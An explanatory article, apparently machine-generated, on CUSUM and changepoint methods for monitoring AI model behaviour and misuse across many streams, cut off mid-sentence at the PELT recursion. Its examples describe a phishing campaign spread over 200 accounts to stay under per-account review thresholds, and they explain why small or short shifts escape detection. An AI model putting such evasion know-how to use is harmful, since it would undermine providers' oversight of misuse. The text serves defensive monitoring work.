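# CUSUM monitoring of many streams: detecting small shared shifts in AI model behaviour and coordinated misuse

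## What is monitored, and what a good alarm must do

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics for deciding, as observations arrive one after another, when to conclude that the process behind them has changed. The best-known tool is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations until their total is too large to be chance. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for factory inspection. A company that runs an AI model, or an auditor who checks one, has much the same problem as a factory inspector, but with data from thousands of sources instead of one production line.

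Suppose the provider of a language model adjusts a safety filter without telling anyone, and every customer's application starts refusing slightly more requests. For a customer with 400 requests a day, average daily refusals rise from about 16 to 16.4. The count falls between 8 and 24 on most days, so nobody at that company has a realistic chance of noticing the change. Someone who could examine the records of a thousand customers together might notice it.

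Or suppose one person wants help with a large phishing campaign, which the provider forbids, and spreads the work over 200 accounts. Each account sends a few requests a day, and each request could pass for ordinary marketing copy. An automatic filter rates these requests slightly more suspicious than average, far below the level at which a human would review the account, so again no single account looks unusual. This change is sparse because it affects only 200 accounts out of a very large number, whereas the filter adjustment is dense because it affects every customer.

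### Streams, scores and shifts

A stream is a sequence of numbers observed over time from one source, such as one account, one customer's deployment or one API endpoint (an address to which software sends its requests for the model). Each number is called a score. One possible score is the share of requests the model refuses each day. Another is an account's average suspicion rating for the day, based on ratings from 0 to 1 that a classifier (a second model trained to recognise a certain kind of content) gives each conversation. An outside auditor with no access to customer traffic can send the model the same questions every morning, known as probe prompts, and use the share of answers that match a stored set as the score.

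All of these numbers vary even when nothing is wrong. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on manufacturing quality at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asked readers to write the letter "a" repeatedly and try to make every copy the same. Nobody can, but each person's copies vary within a certain range and remain distinguishable from another person's. Shewhart concluded that even a controlled quality varies, and he considered a process controlled when past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary.

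That predictable variation is the baseline, which is how a stream behaves before any change. The changepoint is when the behaviour changes, and a shift is a lasting change in the average score. To make streams comparable, analysts measure shifts in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from its average. The customer above has a baseline average of 16 refusals a day and a standard deviation of about 3.9, so a day with 20 refusals has a standardised score of (20 − 16)/3.9, or about 1. The secret filter adjustment raised the average from 16 to 16.4, a shift of about 0.1 standard deviations.

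### False alarms and delay

A monitoring method turns the scores so far into one number, the monitoring statistic, and raises an alarm when that number reaches a threshold. An alarm before any change is a false alarm. The detection delay is the time from a change to the alarm that follows it.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens detection delays. Shewhart treated this tradeoff as a matter of cost. If an unchanged process stays within its limits with probability P, an inspector who checks N samples will look for nonexistent trouble about (1 − P)N times. Widening the limits avoids some of those searches but misses some real trouble. The right width depends on how much a wasted investigation and a missed fault each cost, which differs between a soap factory and a team monitoring AI misuse.

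For monitoring without a planned end, the usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, or ARL: the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed. If every day carries the same small chance p of a false alarm, independently of other days, the ARL is 1/p days. It is only an average, and a rather loose one. About one such monitor in ten gives a false alarm within the first tenth of its ARL, and more than a third run past the full ARL without one. (Quality engineers often write "ARL" for the average wait after a change as well, which invites confusion; "detection delay" is the better name for that.)

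### Why a daily significance test fails

An ordinary significance test, probably the first method a newcomer would try, is designed to be used once. The analyst fixes the sample size in advance, collects the data, and computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed. If a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detection, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Repeating the test each day raises the chance of at least one false alarm above 5%.

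If each day's test uses only that day's data, the chance of getting through n days without a false alarm is 0.95 to the power n, which falls below one half after two weeks. The risk of a false alarm grows more slowly if each test uses all the data collected so far, because today's data set is nearly the same as yesterday's and the two tests mostly agree. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how fast the risk grows in medical trials, where investigators commonly looked at interim results every four to six months and most had no agreed rule for stopping. Its figures are for a comparison of two equally good treatments, tested at the 5% level at equally spaced times.

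| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm, fresh data each time | Chance of at least one false alarm, all data so far (Pocock) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 53% |
| no end | 100% | 100% |

A recent simulation agrees closely. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated two-group studies with 100 interim looks and an unadjusted 5% rule, and 37.6% of the studies produced a false positive. The last row of the table is a mathematical fact. Given unlimited time, random fluctuation will eventually carry the accumulated data past any fixed significance level. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe the same effect in commercial A/B testing, where companies compare two versions of a web page. They reproduce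 the dashboard from a test of two identical versions, in which a user who keeps watching sees the curve cross the 95% significance line.

Pocock used a stricter significance level for each test. With ten planned tests, a level of about 1% on each keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%; with twenty, the level drops to 0.75%. But the investigator has to decide the number of tests in advance, and a team that monitors a deployed model has no fixed end date.

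Newer methods remove that restriction. The always-valid p-values of Johari and colleagues keep their error guarantee whenever the user stops. So do e-values, a measure of evidence designed to stay valid when the data are checked repeatedly. In the same simulation, Patra and Jha's e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of studies. But these methods cap the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test, so they must demand stronger evidence as time passes. A change in the third year then takes longer to detect than the same change in the first week. A monitoring team would usually accept an occasional false alarm, at a known rate, in return for a detection delay that does not depend on how long the system has been running.

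A second difficulty is that old data dilute a recent change. A test on the whole record compares the average since day one with the baseline, and a recent change barely moves that average. Suppose a stream has 1,000 unchanged days followed by 50 days at a shift of 0.5 standard deviations. The average over all 1,050 days is only 0.024 standard deviations from the baseline, which is less than one standard error. The average over the last 50 days is 3.5 standard errors from the baseline, which is strong evidence of a change, but the analyst doesn't know in advance to look at those 50 days.

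### Shewhart's control chart

In 1924, long before these analyses, Shewhart sketched the first control chart, an alarm for use in factories, in a short memorandum. The inspector plots each new measurement, or the average of a small group of measurements, in time order. A centre line marks the baseline average, and two lines mark the control limits, three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a cause.

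Shewhart chose three standard deviations from experience rather than theory, because it seemed to balance the costs acceptably. A theorem of Chebyshev guarantees that at least eight ninths of the points from an unchanged process fall within three standard deviations, whatever the distribution, but that guarantee is too weak to be of much use. If the scores follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), chance alone puts a point outside the limits only 0.27% of the time, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, compared with the one ninth that the theorem allows. The ARL is then about 370 points.

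Many AI scores are counts of rare events, which the bell curve describes poorly. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a count that averages 0.8 and follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. Its chance of crossing the upper limit is 0.9%, about nine times the nominal 0.1%. An account that averages less than one flagged request a day would be such a stream.

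The more serious weakness is that the basic rule treats each point separately. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives a simulated example with a baseline average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After seven readings the average rises to about 56.5, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations. All eight later readings lie above the centre line, but none comes near the upper limit of 65, and the highest reading in the series, 60.7, came before the change. The eight later readings average 58, about 4.5 standard errors above the baseline, but the rule does not detect the shift because it never combines readings.

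The same chapter reports that, on average, a shift of three standard deviations takes 2 observations to detect, a shift of one takes 44, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes 155. Inspectors can shorten the delay by adding rules about runs of points on one side of the centre line, but these rules also cause many more false alarms.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out how to accumulate evidence properly, as part of an effort to make industrial inspection more efficient. He published the method, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

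The test compares two exact hypotheses, for instance that a stream's average standardised score is 0 or that it is δ. For each observation, the analyst divides its probability under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first, takes the logarithm, and adds the result to a running total. If scores are normally distributed, a score of x adds δx − δ²/2. The analyst concludes that the shift is real if the total reaches an upper boundary, concludes that there is no shift if it reaches a lower boundary, and otherwise continues sampling. For a false-alarm probability α and a probability β of missing a real shift, the upper boundary is approximately ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower is approximately ln(β/(1 − α)).

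With δ = 0.5 and a 5% rate for both errors, the boundaries are at +2.94 and −2.94. A score of 1 adds 0.375 to the total and a score of 0 subtracts 0.125. By Wald's approximation, which runs slightly low, the test needs about 21 observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs 44. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

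Wald's test is therefore as fast as possible at distinguishing a shift present from the first observation from no shift at all, and it ends once it reaches a result. But a monitored stream is normally fine at the start and may change on day 1,000. By then the test would have ended long ago with the correct result of no shift.

Removing the lower boundary, so that the test can only end in an alarm, does not help much. While nothing is wrong, the total falls by 0.125 a day on average, so after 1,000 days it stands near −125. A shift of 0.5 would then raise it by 0.125 a day on average, and it would take about another 1,000 days to get back to zero. In 1954, Page prevented this by never letting the total fall below zero.

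### The running example

A monitoring team follows 1,000 streams. Each yields one standardised score a day, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 until something changes. At an unknown time, the average rises to 0.1 in some or all of the streams and stays there. The team will tolerate one false alarm in 10,000 days.

The secret filter adjustment was a shift of 0.1, which is very small. If someone picked one day before the change and one day after it from the same affected stream, the later day would have the higher score about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if nothing had changed.

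The target of 10,000 days, a little over 27 years, applies to the 1,000 streams as a whole, not to each one. A large provider might well run a hundred such monitors, for different products, languages and kinds of harm. Even with this target, it would then face a false alarm roughly every 100 days and have to investigate each one.

We first assume that the scores are normally distributed and independent, both from day to day and from stream to stream. Real traffic violates both kinds of independence. Customers send different requests at weekends, and a popular news story can raise the scores of thousands of accounts on the same afternoon.

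## 1954 to 1986: Page's cumulative sum test and its optimality

Page, who worked at the University of Cambridge, wanted a rule for factories that produce articles continuously. An inspector measures articles from the line one after another and decides each time whether to let production run or to stop it and look for a fault. In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), Page judged such a rule by two averages. The first, the ARL, is the average number of articles inspected before the rule stops a line that is working properly, and it measures the money wasted on false alarms. The second, the detection delay for a fault present from the start, is the average number inspected before the rule stops a faulty line, and it measures the scrap produced in the meantime.

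### The recursion

Page proposed restarting Wald's test each time it ends with the conclusion that there is no shift, and raising the alarm the first time it ends with the opposite conclusion. If the test's lower boundary lies well below zero, a change may arrive while the total stands at −2, say, and the first two units of new evidence only bring the total back to zero. Page suggested on intuitive grounds that the boundary should be zero. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* lists four later papers that proved this formally.

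With the boundary at zero, each test ends in "no shift" as soon as its total falls to zero or below, and the next test begins at zero. The whole series of tests then reduces to one line:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)]), with W(0) = 0.

Here x is the newest observation, f₀ is the probability density of an observation before the change, and f₁ is the density after it. The test raises an alarm when W first reaches a threshold h.

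For standardised, normally distributed scores whose average moves from 0 to d, the densities are proportional to exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − d)²/2). The logarithm of their ratio is x²/2 − (x − d)²/2, which simplifies to d·x − d²/2. So

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + d·x − d²/2).

A score above d/2, halfway between the old average and the new one, raises the sum. The average increment is −d²/2 before the change and +d²/2 after it. The average increment after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation provides.

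The same recursion also comes from looking each day for the strongest evidence that a change has already happened. For each possible starting day, an analyst adds up the log-likelihood ratios from that day until now, then takes the largest of these sums. The best starting day is always either yesterday's best starting day or today, so the analyst only has to remember one number. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) derives CUSUM in this way, as a likelihood ratio maximised over the unknown changepoint. The last time W was at zero is then the natural estimate of when the change occurred.

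The reset lets the test detect a change when nobody knows in advance when it will happen. W is the height of Wald's running total above its lowest point so far, so it stays near zero however long the stream behaves normally and however far the total sinks. A change in the third year therefore takes no longer to detect than one in the first month.

### Ten observations by hand

This example uses a shift of one standard deviation and a threshold of 4 to keep the arithmetic easy. Each score x adds x − 0.5 to the sum. The scores below are invented, and the change comes after the fourth.

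| Observation | Score x | x − 0.5 | Total without reset | CUSUM W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The sum rises slightly at the third score and returns to zero at the fourth. From the fifth onwards it rises almost steadily, passing 4 at the tenth observation. No single score reaches 2, so Shewhart's three-standard-deviation limit would have given no signal. The total without reset ends at only 3.1 because it still includes the −1.8 from before the change. The last zero, at observation 4, is used to estimate when the change happened. The estimate happens to be exactly right here, but with real data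 it is often off by several observations.

Many scores from AI systems are yes or no, such as whether the model refused a request. To detect a rise in the yes rate from p₀ to p₁, the test adds ln(p₁/p₀) to the sum for each yes and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative, for each no. For a rise in the refusal rate from 4% to 6%, each refusal adds 0.405 and each answered request subtracts 0.021, so one refusal offsets about 19 answered requests.

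For the customer with 400 requests a day, the secret filter adjustment raised the refusal rate only from 4% to 4.1%. Each refusal then adds 0.0247 to the sum, and each answer subtracts 0.00104. After the change, the sum gains about 0.005 per day on average, the same as it would gain from one standardised daily count. Checking after every request could therefore raise the alarm at most some hours earlier.

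### Threshold, ARL and delay

As the threshold h rises, the ARL grows exponentially, while the delay grows only in proportion to h. Before the change, the sum tends downwards, and a climb from zero has a probability of at most e^−h of reaching h before it falls back, so it takes at least about e^h attempts for one to succeed. After the change, the sum gains d²/2 per observation on average. Raising h by 1 therefore multiplies the ARL by nearly three and adds a fixed 2/d² observations to the delay.

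Usable formulas follow if one treats W as a continuous path that cannot go below zero, with an average slope of −d²/2 and a variance of d² per observation. Let u(w) be the expected time to reach h from the level w. Each moment that passes must shorten the expected remaining time by the same amount on average, which gives the equation

(d²/2)·u″ − (d²/2)·u′ = −1,

with u(h) = 0 at the threshold and u′(0) = 0 at the barrier. Solving it and starting from w = 0 gives the ARL. After the change the slope is +d²/2, the sign of the middle term flips, and the same calculation gives the delay:

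ARL ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / (d²/2)

delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / (d²/2)

For a single stream of the running example, d = 0.1, so d²/2 is 0.005. An ARL of 10,000 days requires e^h − h − 1 = 50, so h is about 4.0. The delay is then (0.018 + 3.007)/0.005, or about 605 days. A customer who watched only their own refusals, using the best-known method, would typically need about twenty months to notice the adjusted filter.

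Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, open with a simulation of this shift, with the average moving from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The change can't be seen in the plotted data, and their alarm comes roughly 500 observations after the change. They used a Bayesian relative of CUSUM with a different limit on false alarms, and one simulated run is weak evidence, but the delay is of the same order of magnitude.

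The formulas ignore overshoot. Real scores arrive one at a time, so the sum jumps past h instead of just touching it, and it would also jump below zero if the reset did not stop it. The statistician David Siegmund corrected for this by replacing h with h + 1.17d in both formulas. The correction makes little difference for a shift of 0.1. With h = 4.0, it raises the calculated ARL from 10,000 days to about 11,300 and the delay from 605 days to 628. It matters much more for large shifts. With d = 1 and h = 4, as in the worked example, it raises the calculated ARL from 99 observations to about 340.

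Both formulas have d² in the denominator, so at a given threshold a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. At a given ARL the delay grows somewhat less than this, because when d is small the sum moves more slowly and has fewer chances to cross the threshold in a given time, so the analyst can use a lower h. With one false alarm in 10,000 days, the delay is about 15 days for a shift of 1, 49 days for 0.5, 605 days for 0.1 and 1,480 days for 0.05. The 1/d² rule is still a fair first guess.

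To catch decreases as well as increases, an analyst runs a second CUSUM on the scores with their signs reversed. Each CUSUM must then have twice the ARL intended for the pair. In the running example, this lengthens the delay from 605 to about 730 days. By the formulas above, a two-sided CUSUM with an ARL of 370 detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 observations, compared with 44 for Shewhart's chart with the same ARL. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM takes about 29 observations and Shewhart's chart takes 155.

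### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page had good intuition, but he had not proved that his rule was the best possible. Defining "best" took some care, because the detection delay depends on when the change occurs and on the value of the sum at that time. A rule can be quick to detect a change on day 1 but slow to detect one on day 500, and no rule is best for every changepoint.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, chose to judge a rule by its worst-case delay. This is the largest expected delay over all changepoints and all possible records of observations up to the changepoint, leaving out sets of records that have probability zero. Each expected delay is computed given the record, and counts as zero if the rule has already raised an alarm. The problem is to find the rule with the smallest worst-case delay among all rules with an ARL of at least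 γ.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest achievable one tends to 1 as γ grows without limit. Both delays grow like ln γ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is d²/2 for a normal shift. In the more intuitive half of the proof, a new copy of Wald's test starts every day, with an upper boundary at ln γ and no lower one. In unchanged data, each copy has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever reaching its boundary. Lorden showed that stopping as soon as any copy stops gives an ARL of at least γ, and that the delay is on average no longer than that of a single test started at the change. This rule is CUSUM with h = ln γ. The other half, showing that no rule can do better to leading order, needed a much more intricate argument.

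A ratio that tends to 1 still allows the extra delay to keep growing, provided that it grows more slowly than ln γ, and does not guarantee anything about a particular ARL such as 10,000. Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986) proved an exact result in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. For every γ of at least 1, if the analyst picks the threshold so that CUSUM's ARL is exactly γ, then no rule with an ARL of γ or more has a smaller worst-case delay.

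The difference matters in practice for small shifts. For a single stream of the running example, Lorden's limiting formula gives a delay of ln(10,000)/0.005, or about 1,840 days, which is three times the actual delay. A team that relied on the simple guarantee that the ARL is at least e^h would set the threshold at 9.2. It would then have one false alarm in roughly two million days and take about 1,640 days to detect a real shift. The limiting theory is accurate only when ln γ is large compared with the terms it drops, and ln γ isn't large enough at a shift of 0.1.

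Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that CUSUM's delay is longest when the change comes while W = 0, because the sum can never be lower than zero. The 605-day delay is therefore the worst case. On a typical day W is a little above zero, and the average delay is closer to 530 days.

Some statisticians consider Lorden's criterion too pessimistic. In 1985 Pollak used a milder one in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, which averages over the records that have not yet caused an alarm and takes the worst case only over the changepoint. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a later result in which Lorden's criterion corresponds to an adversary who sees the observations and times the change accordingly, and Pollak's to one who knows only how the rule performs on average. Someone who spreads a phishing campaign over many accounts would rarely see the monitor's scores, so the milder criterion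 seems more natural for misuse. CUSUM has the same worst-case delay under both criteria, but it is exactly optimal only under Lorden's.

Moustakides's theorem also implies that with one stream, a shift of 0.1 and an ARL of 10,000 days, no statistic can bring the worst-case delay below about 605 days. Shortening the delay requires accepting more frequent false alarms, using scores that separate the two situations better, or adding evidence from other streams.

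The main alternative to CUSUM is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s. CUSUM uses the likelihood ratio for the most favourable starting day, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting days. Its recursion is R(t) = (1 + R(t − 1)) × f₁(x)/f₀(x), starting from zero, and its ARL is at least as large as the threshold for R. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, proved that Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay when the change comes very late, after many false alarms and restarts. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite numerical comparisons in which CUSUM is faster for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts is faster for late ones. Both delays grow like ln γ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the size of the shift affects the delay much more than the choice of procedure does.

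### When the assumptions fail

The theorem covers a single stream of independent observations with known distributions before and after the change. Correlation between successive observations can make false alarms far more frequent than the formulas suggest. The criterion also assumes that a change lasts until it is detected. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that this criterion may be the wrong goal for a change of limited length, if an alarm after the change has ended is worth little. A thirty-day misuse campaign with a shift of 0.1 adds only 0.15 to the sum on average, against a threshold of 4.0, so CUSUM on one account would almost certainly miss it.

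Detecting small shifts requires a very exact estimate of the distribution before the change, which is hard to get even with plentiful past data. Suppose the team's estimate of the baseline average is 0.05 standard deviations too low. Every score is then slightly too high, the sum no longer tends downwards when nothing has changed, and the ARL drops from 10,000 days to about 1,600. If the estimate is 0.05 too high, the ARL does not fall, but the delay rises from 605 days to about 1,600. Errors of this size are common, because an average over 400 unchanged days has a standard error of 0.05.

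Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, studied rules that don't require a known baseline. For a normally distributed stream, such a rule uses only differences between observations, which don't depend on the unknown starting average. Gordon and Pollak showed that for Shiryaev–Roberts rules of this kind, the ARL at high thresholds is nearly the same as if the baseline were known. But such a rule cannot detect a shift that was present from the first observation, because that shift leaves the differences unchanged.

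The distribution after the change is harder to know. Pollak and Tartakovsky concede that it is unknown in practice and treat the theory with known distributions as a benchmark for the best achievable performance. To run CUSUM, the analyst has to put some value of d into the recursion. The table shows the effect of a wrong value, calculated with the continuous-time approximation and with the threshold always set for an ARL of 10,000 days.

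| Actual shift | Delay if d is right | Delay with d = 0.1 | Delay with d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,480 days | 1,610 days | 3,690 days |
| 0.1 | 605 days | 605 days | 1,490 days |
| 0.2 | 217 days | 245 days | 348 days |
| 0.5 | 49 days | 87 days | 49 days |
| 1 | 15 days | 42 days | 18 days |

A wrong guess does not affect the false-alarm rate, because the ARL depends only on how the stream behaves before the change. It lengthens the delay, and guessing too high lengthens it more than guessing too low. With d = 0.5, a score has to exceed 0.25 to count as evidence of a shift, so after a real shift of 0.1 the sum still tends downwards and reaches the threshold only by chance. With d = 0.1, large shifts take two or three times as long to detect as they need to, but the delay is weeks rather than years. *Change Detection Algorithms* gives three ways to choose d: the smallest shift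 worth detecting, the most likely shift, or the shift that would do most harm if missed. For a team worried about small, lasting changes, the first looks safest.

With the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR), the analyst doesn't have to guess the size of the shift. Each day, the analyst maximises the likelihood ratio over both the size of the shift and its starting day. For normal scores with a known baseline, the analyst sums the scores since each candidate day, divides each sum by the square root of the number of days it covers, and raises an alarm if the largest result in absolute value exceeds a threshold. Lorden showed that a rule of this kind, with a suitable threshold, is asymptotically as good for every size of shift as a CUSUM designed for that size.

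Unlike CUSUM, the GLR has no one-line recursion, so the analyst must keep past scores and compare a growing number of candidate starting days. Analysts commonly limit the search to starting days within a recent window. The window must be long enough for evidence of the smallest shift of interest to accumulate, which takes many hundreds of days for a shift of 0.1. Veeravalli and Banerjee also report that a CUSUM-type rule designed for the least favourable change in a given range can clearly outperform the GLR for some shifts and moderate false-alarm rates, while keeping the simple recursion. At the shift a CUSUM is designed for, Moustakides's theorem implies that the GLR cannot have a shorter worst-case delay at the same ARL.

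## 1974 onwards: finding when the change happened with binary segmentation

After an alarm, a monitoring team has good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't yet know when. Knowing the date often leads the team to the cause. Engineers log every release, so a date accurate to a few days may leave one or two releases to investigate instead of the hundreds from the past two years. Dating a change is easier than detecting it live in one respect, because the team works on stored scores and can use observations from before and after the change.

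### The alarm date and the last zero

A genuine alarm always comes after the change. The team can't date the change by subtracting a typical delay, because the delay depends on the size of the shift, which the team rarely knows. The alarm also tends to follow a run of unusually high scores, so the scores just before it make the shift look larger than it is.

The last day on which the CUSUM was zero is a better estimate, but it is also biased. Wu (2019), in *Estimation of common change point and isolation of changed panels*, simulated 100 streams, 10 of which shifted by half a standard deviation on the same day. A live alarm based on all the streams came an average of 26 days after the change. Wu then took the last zero of each stream that a further test identified as changed. The median of these dates was about 2 days too early, and the mean was 5 days too early.

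When Wu raised the shift to 2 without retuning the CUSUMs, the alarm came after only 6 days, but the median estimated date of the change was 5.5 days too early. A CUSUM may already be slightly above zero by chance on the day of the change. It hardly ever returns to zero after a strong shift, so its last zero usually falls on or before the changepoint. If the shift is weak, the CUSUM sometimes returns to zero after the changepoint, which makes some estimates too late and partly offsets the early ones.

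### The retrospective CUSUM statistic

With a stored record of n scores, an analyst can try every possible split. For a split after observation b, the retrospective CUSUM statistic is

C(b) = √(b(n − b)/n) × |average of the first b scores − average of the last n − b scores|.

If the scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(n/(b(n − b))), so C(b) is the difference measured in standard errors. Without the square-root factor, C(b) would often be largest near either end by chance, because one of the two averages there comes from only a few scores. The estimated changepoint is the split with the largest C(b).

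This statistic shares its name with Page's but has no reset. The analyst also doesn't need to know the baseline or guess the size of the shift, because both averages come from the data. The table shows it applied to the series 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2.

| Split after observation | Average before | Average after | C(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.56 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.63 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.86 | 2.21 |
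| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 3.16 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 2.50 | 2.84 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 2.50 | 1.74 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.63 |

The maximum, 3.16, is at b = 5, where the series visibly jumps. The same split gives the best least-squares fit. The squared errors of the ten scores add up to 12.4 around a single average, but only 2.4 around separate averages for the two halves. For any split of any series, this reduction equals the square of the statistic at that split, here 3.16² ≈ 10.

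Even in a series with no change, one of the n − 1 splits has the largest C(b), so the analyst needs a threshold that allows for picking the largest. *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (Fryzlewicz, 2014) uses √(2 ln n) times the standard deviation of the noise, after checking by simulation that this multiple works well. With a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 2.15 for 10 observations and 3.72 for 1,000. The largest C(b) in the example is well above its threshold.

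### Splitting again and again

A record of several years may contain more than one change. Binary segmentation extends the search for one change to a search for any number:

1. Compute C(b) for every split of the record and find the largest value.
2. If that value is below the threshold, stop and report no change in this stretch.
3. Otherwise, record the split as a changepoint and cut the data there.
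4. Repeat from step 1 on each of the two pieces.

In the example, the first pass cuts the series after the fifth observation. Within each half the largest C(b) is only 0.45, so the procedure stops with one changepoint.

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, trace binary segmentation to Scott and Knott, who in 1974 wanted to group the averages from an analysis of variance. Fryzlewicz credits Vostrikova (1981) with first studying it for random processes. Vostrikova proved that, for a fixed number of changes, the method recovers their number and relative positions as the record grows.

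Binary segmentation is simple and fast, with computing time roughly proportional to n ln n. Its false alarms are also easy to control. *Nonparametric Detection of Multiple Location-Scale Change Points via Wild Binary Segmentation* (2021) points out that when nothing has changed, the chance of reporting any change depends only on the threshold of the first test.

### A faulty update and its rollback

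Binary segmentation can miss a brief change because each pass looks for only one change in a stretch that may contain several. Suppose a faulty update raises a stream's average score by one standard deviation on day 481 of a 1,000-day record, and the provider rolls it back after day 520. A split at the start of the fault compares 480 normal days with 520 days of which only 40 are abnormal. The two averages differ by 0.077, so C(b) is about 1.2 ignoring noise, and no other split gives a higher value. The threshold is 3.72, so binary segmentation will normally stop at the first step and report no change. Page's CUSUM, designed for a shift of 1, would typically have raised an alarm about 15 days into the fault. The team could then have a genuine alarm that the retrospective analysis fails to confirm.

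Fryzlewicz gives an example with 300 observations and changes after observations 130, 150 and 170, in which the middle jump offsets the two outer ones. The largest C(b) for the whole record falls near observation 100 and misses all three changes. Fryzlewicz also proves a guarantee for binary segmentation, but it requires the gaps between changes to grow faster than the record length to the power ¾, even when the jumps are large. For a record of 10,000 observations, the length to the power ¾ is 1,000.

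The remedy is to look at shorter stretches. In the rollback example, the stretch from day 1 to day 520 contains only the first change, and there C(b) averages 6.1 at the correct split. The analyst doesn't know in advance where to find such a stretch, and testing every possible one takes too long on large data sets. Fryzlewicz's wild binary segmentation draws many random intervals, computes the statistic in each, and takes the split with the largest value as the first candidate. If that value passes the threshold, the method cuts the record there and repeats the search on each side, using only intervals that lie wholly within one piece.

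Fryzlewicz recommends 5,000 intervals for records of up to a few thousand observations. In the rollback example, roughly 100 of the 5,000 would contain exactly one of the two changes, with at least 30 abnormal days and 40 normal ones. That is plenty, although by Fryzlewicz's formula a guaranteed result would require about 57,000 intervals in this case.

Random intervals are wasteful because many are long and overlap heavily. *Seeded Binary Segmentation* (Kovács, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaces them with a fixed design. In its simplest form, the first layer is the whole record, the second is three overlapping intervals of half that length, the third is seven intervals of a quarter of that length, and so on. For 1,000 observations, this design's intervals have a combined length of at most 60,000, compared with about 1.7 million for 5,000 random ones. Kovács and colleagues recommend a finer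 design, in which interval lengths shrink by a factor of √2 from each layer to the next. One of its intervals runs from day 162 to day 516, where the faulty update gives an average C(b) of 5.7, close to the best possible 6.1.

Methods also differ in how they choose among the candidates. Wild binary segmentation takes the one with the largest value first. The "narrowest over threshold" rule takes the shortest interval whose value passes the threshold, because a short interval is less likely to contain two changes. Kovács and colleagues report errors in Fryzlewicz's proof that the largest-value rule is close to optimal, and prove that seeded intervals with the narrowest-over-threshold rule achieve the best possible rates. In their simulations, however, choosing the largest value often did at least as well. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) still uses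 the narrowest-over-threshold rule, with random intervals.

A very small shift in a single stream is still hard to detect. A temporary shift of size d that lasts L days can give an average C(b) of at most d√L. For that average to reach even the threshold of 3.72, a shift of 0.1 would have to last almost 1,400 days before the rollback.

### Exact search with PELT

Binary segmentation never revisits a cut, and its first cut must improve the fit enough on its own. Exact methods instead compare complete sets of changepoints. They score each set by adding the squared error within its segments to a fixed penalty for each changepoint, then choose the set with the lowest score.

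A common penalty is 2 ln n per changepoint, or 13.8 for 1,000 observations. In the rollback example, the best single changepoint reduces the squared error by only about 1.5, less than its penalty. The two correct changepoints together reduce it by about 38, more than their combined penalty of 27.6, so the exact method will usually accept both.

A record of 1,000 days has far too many possible sets to list, but a recursion finds the best one. Let F(s) be the lowest cost for the first s days. The last changepoint before day s must fall on some day t, so

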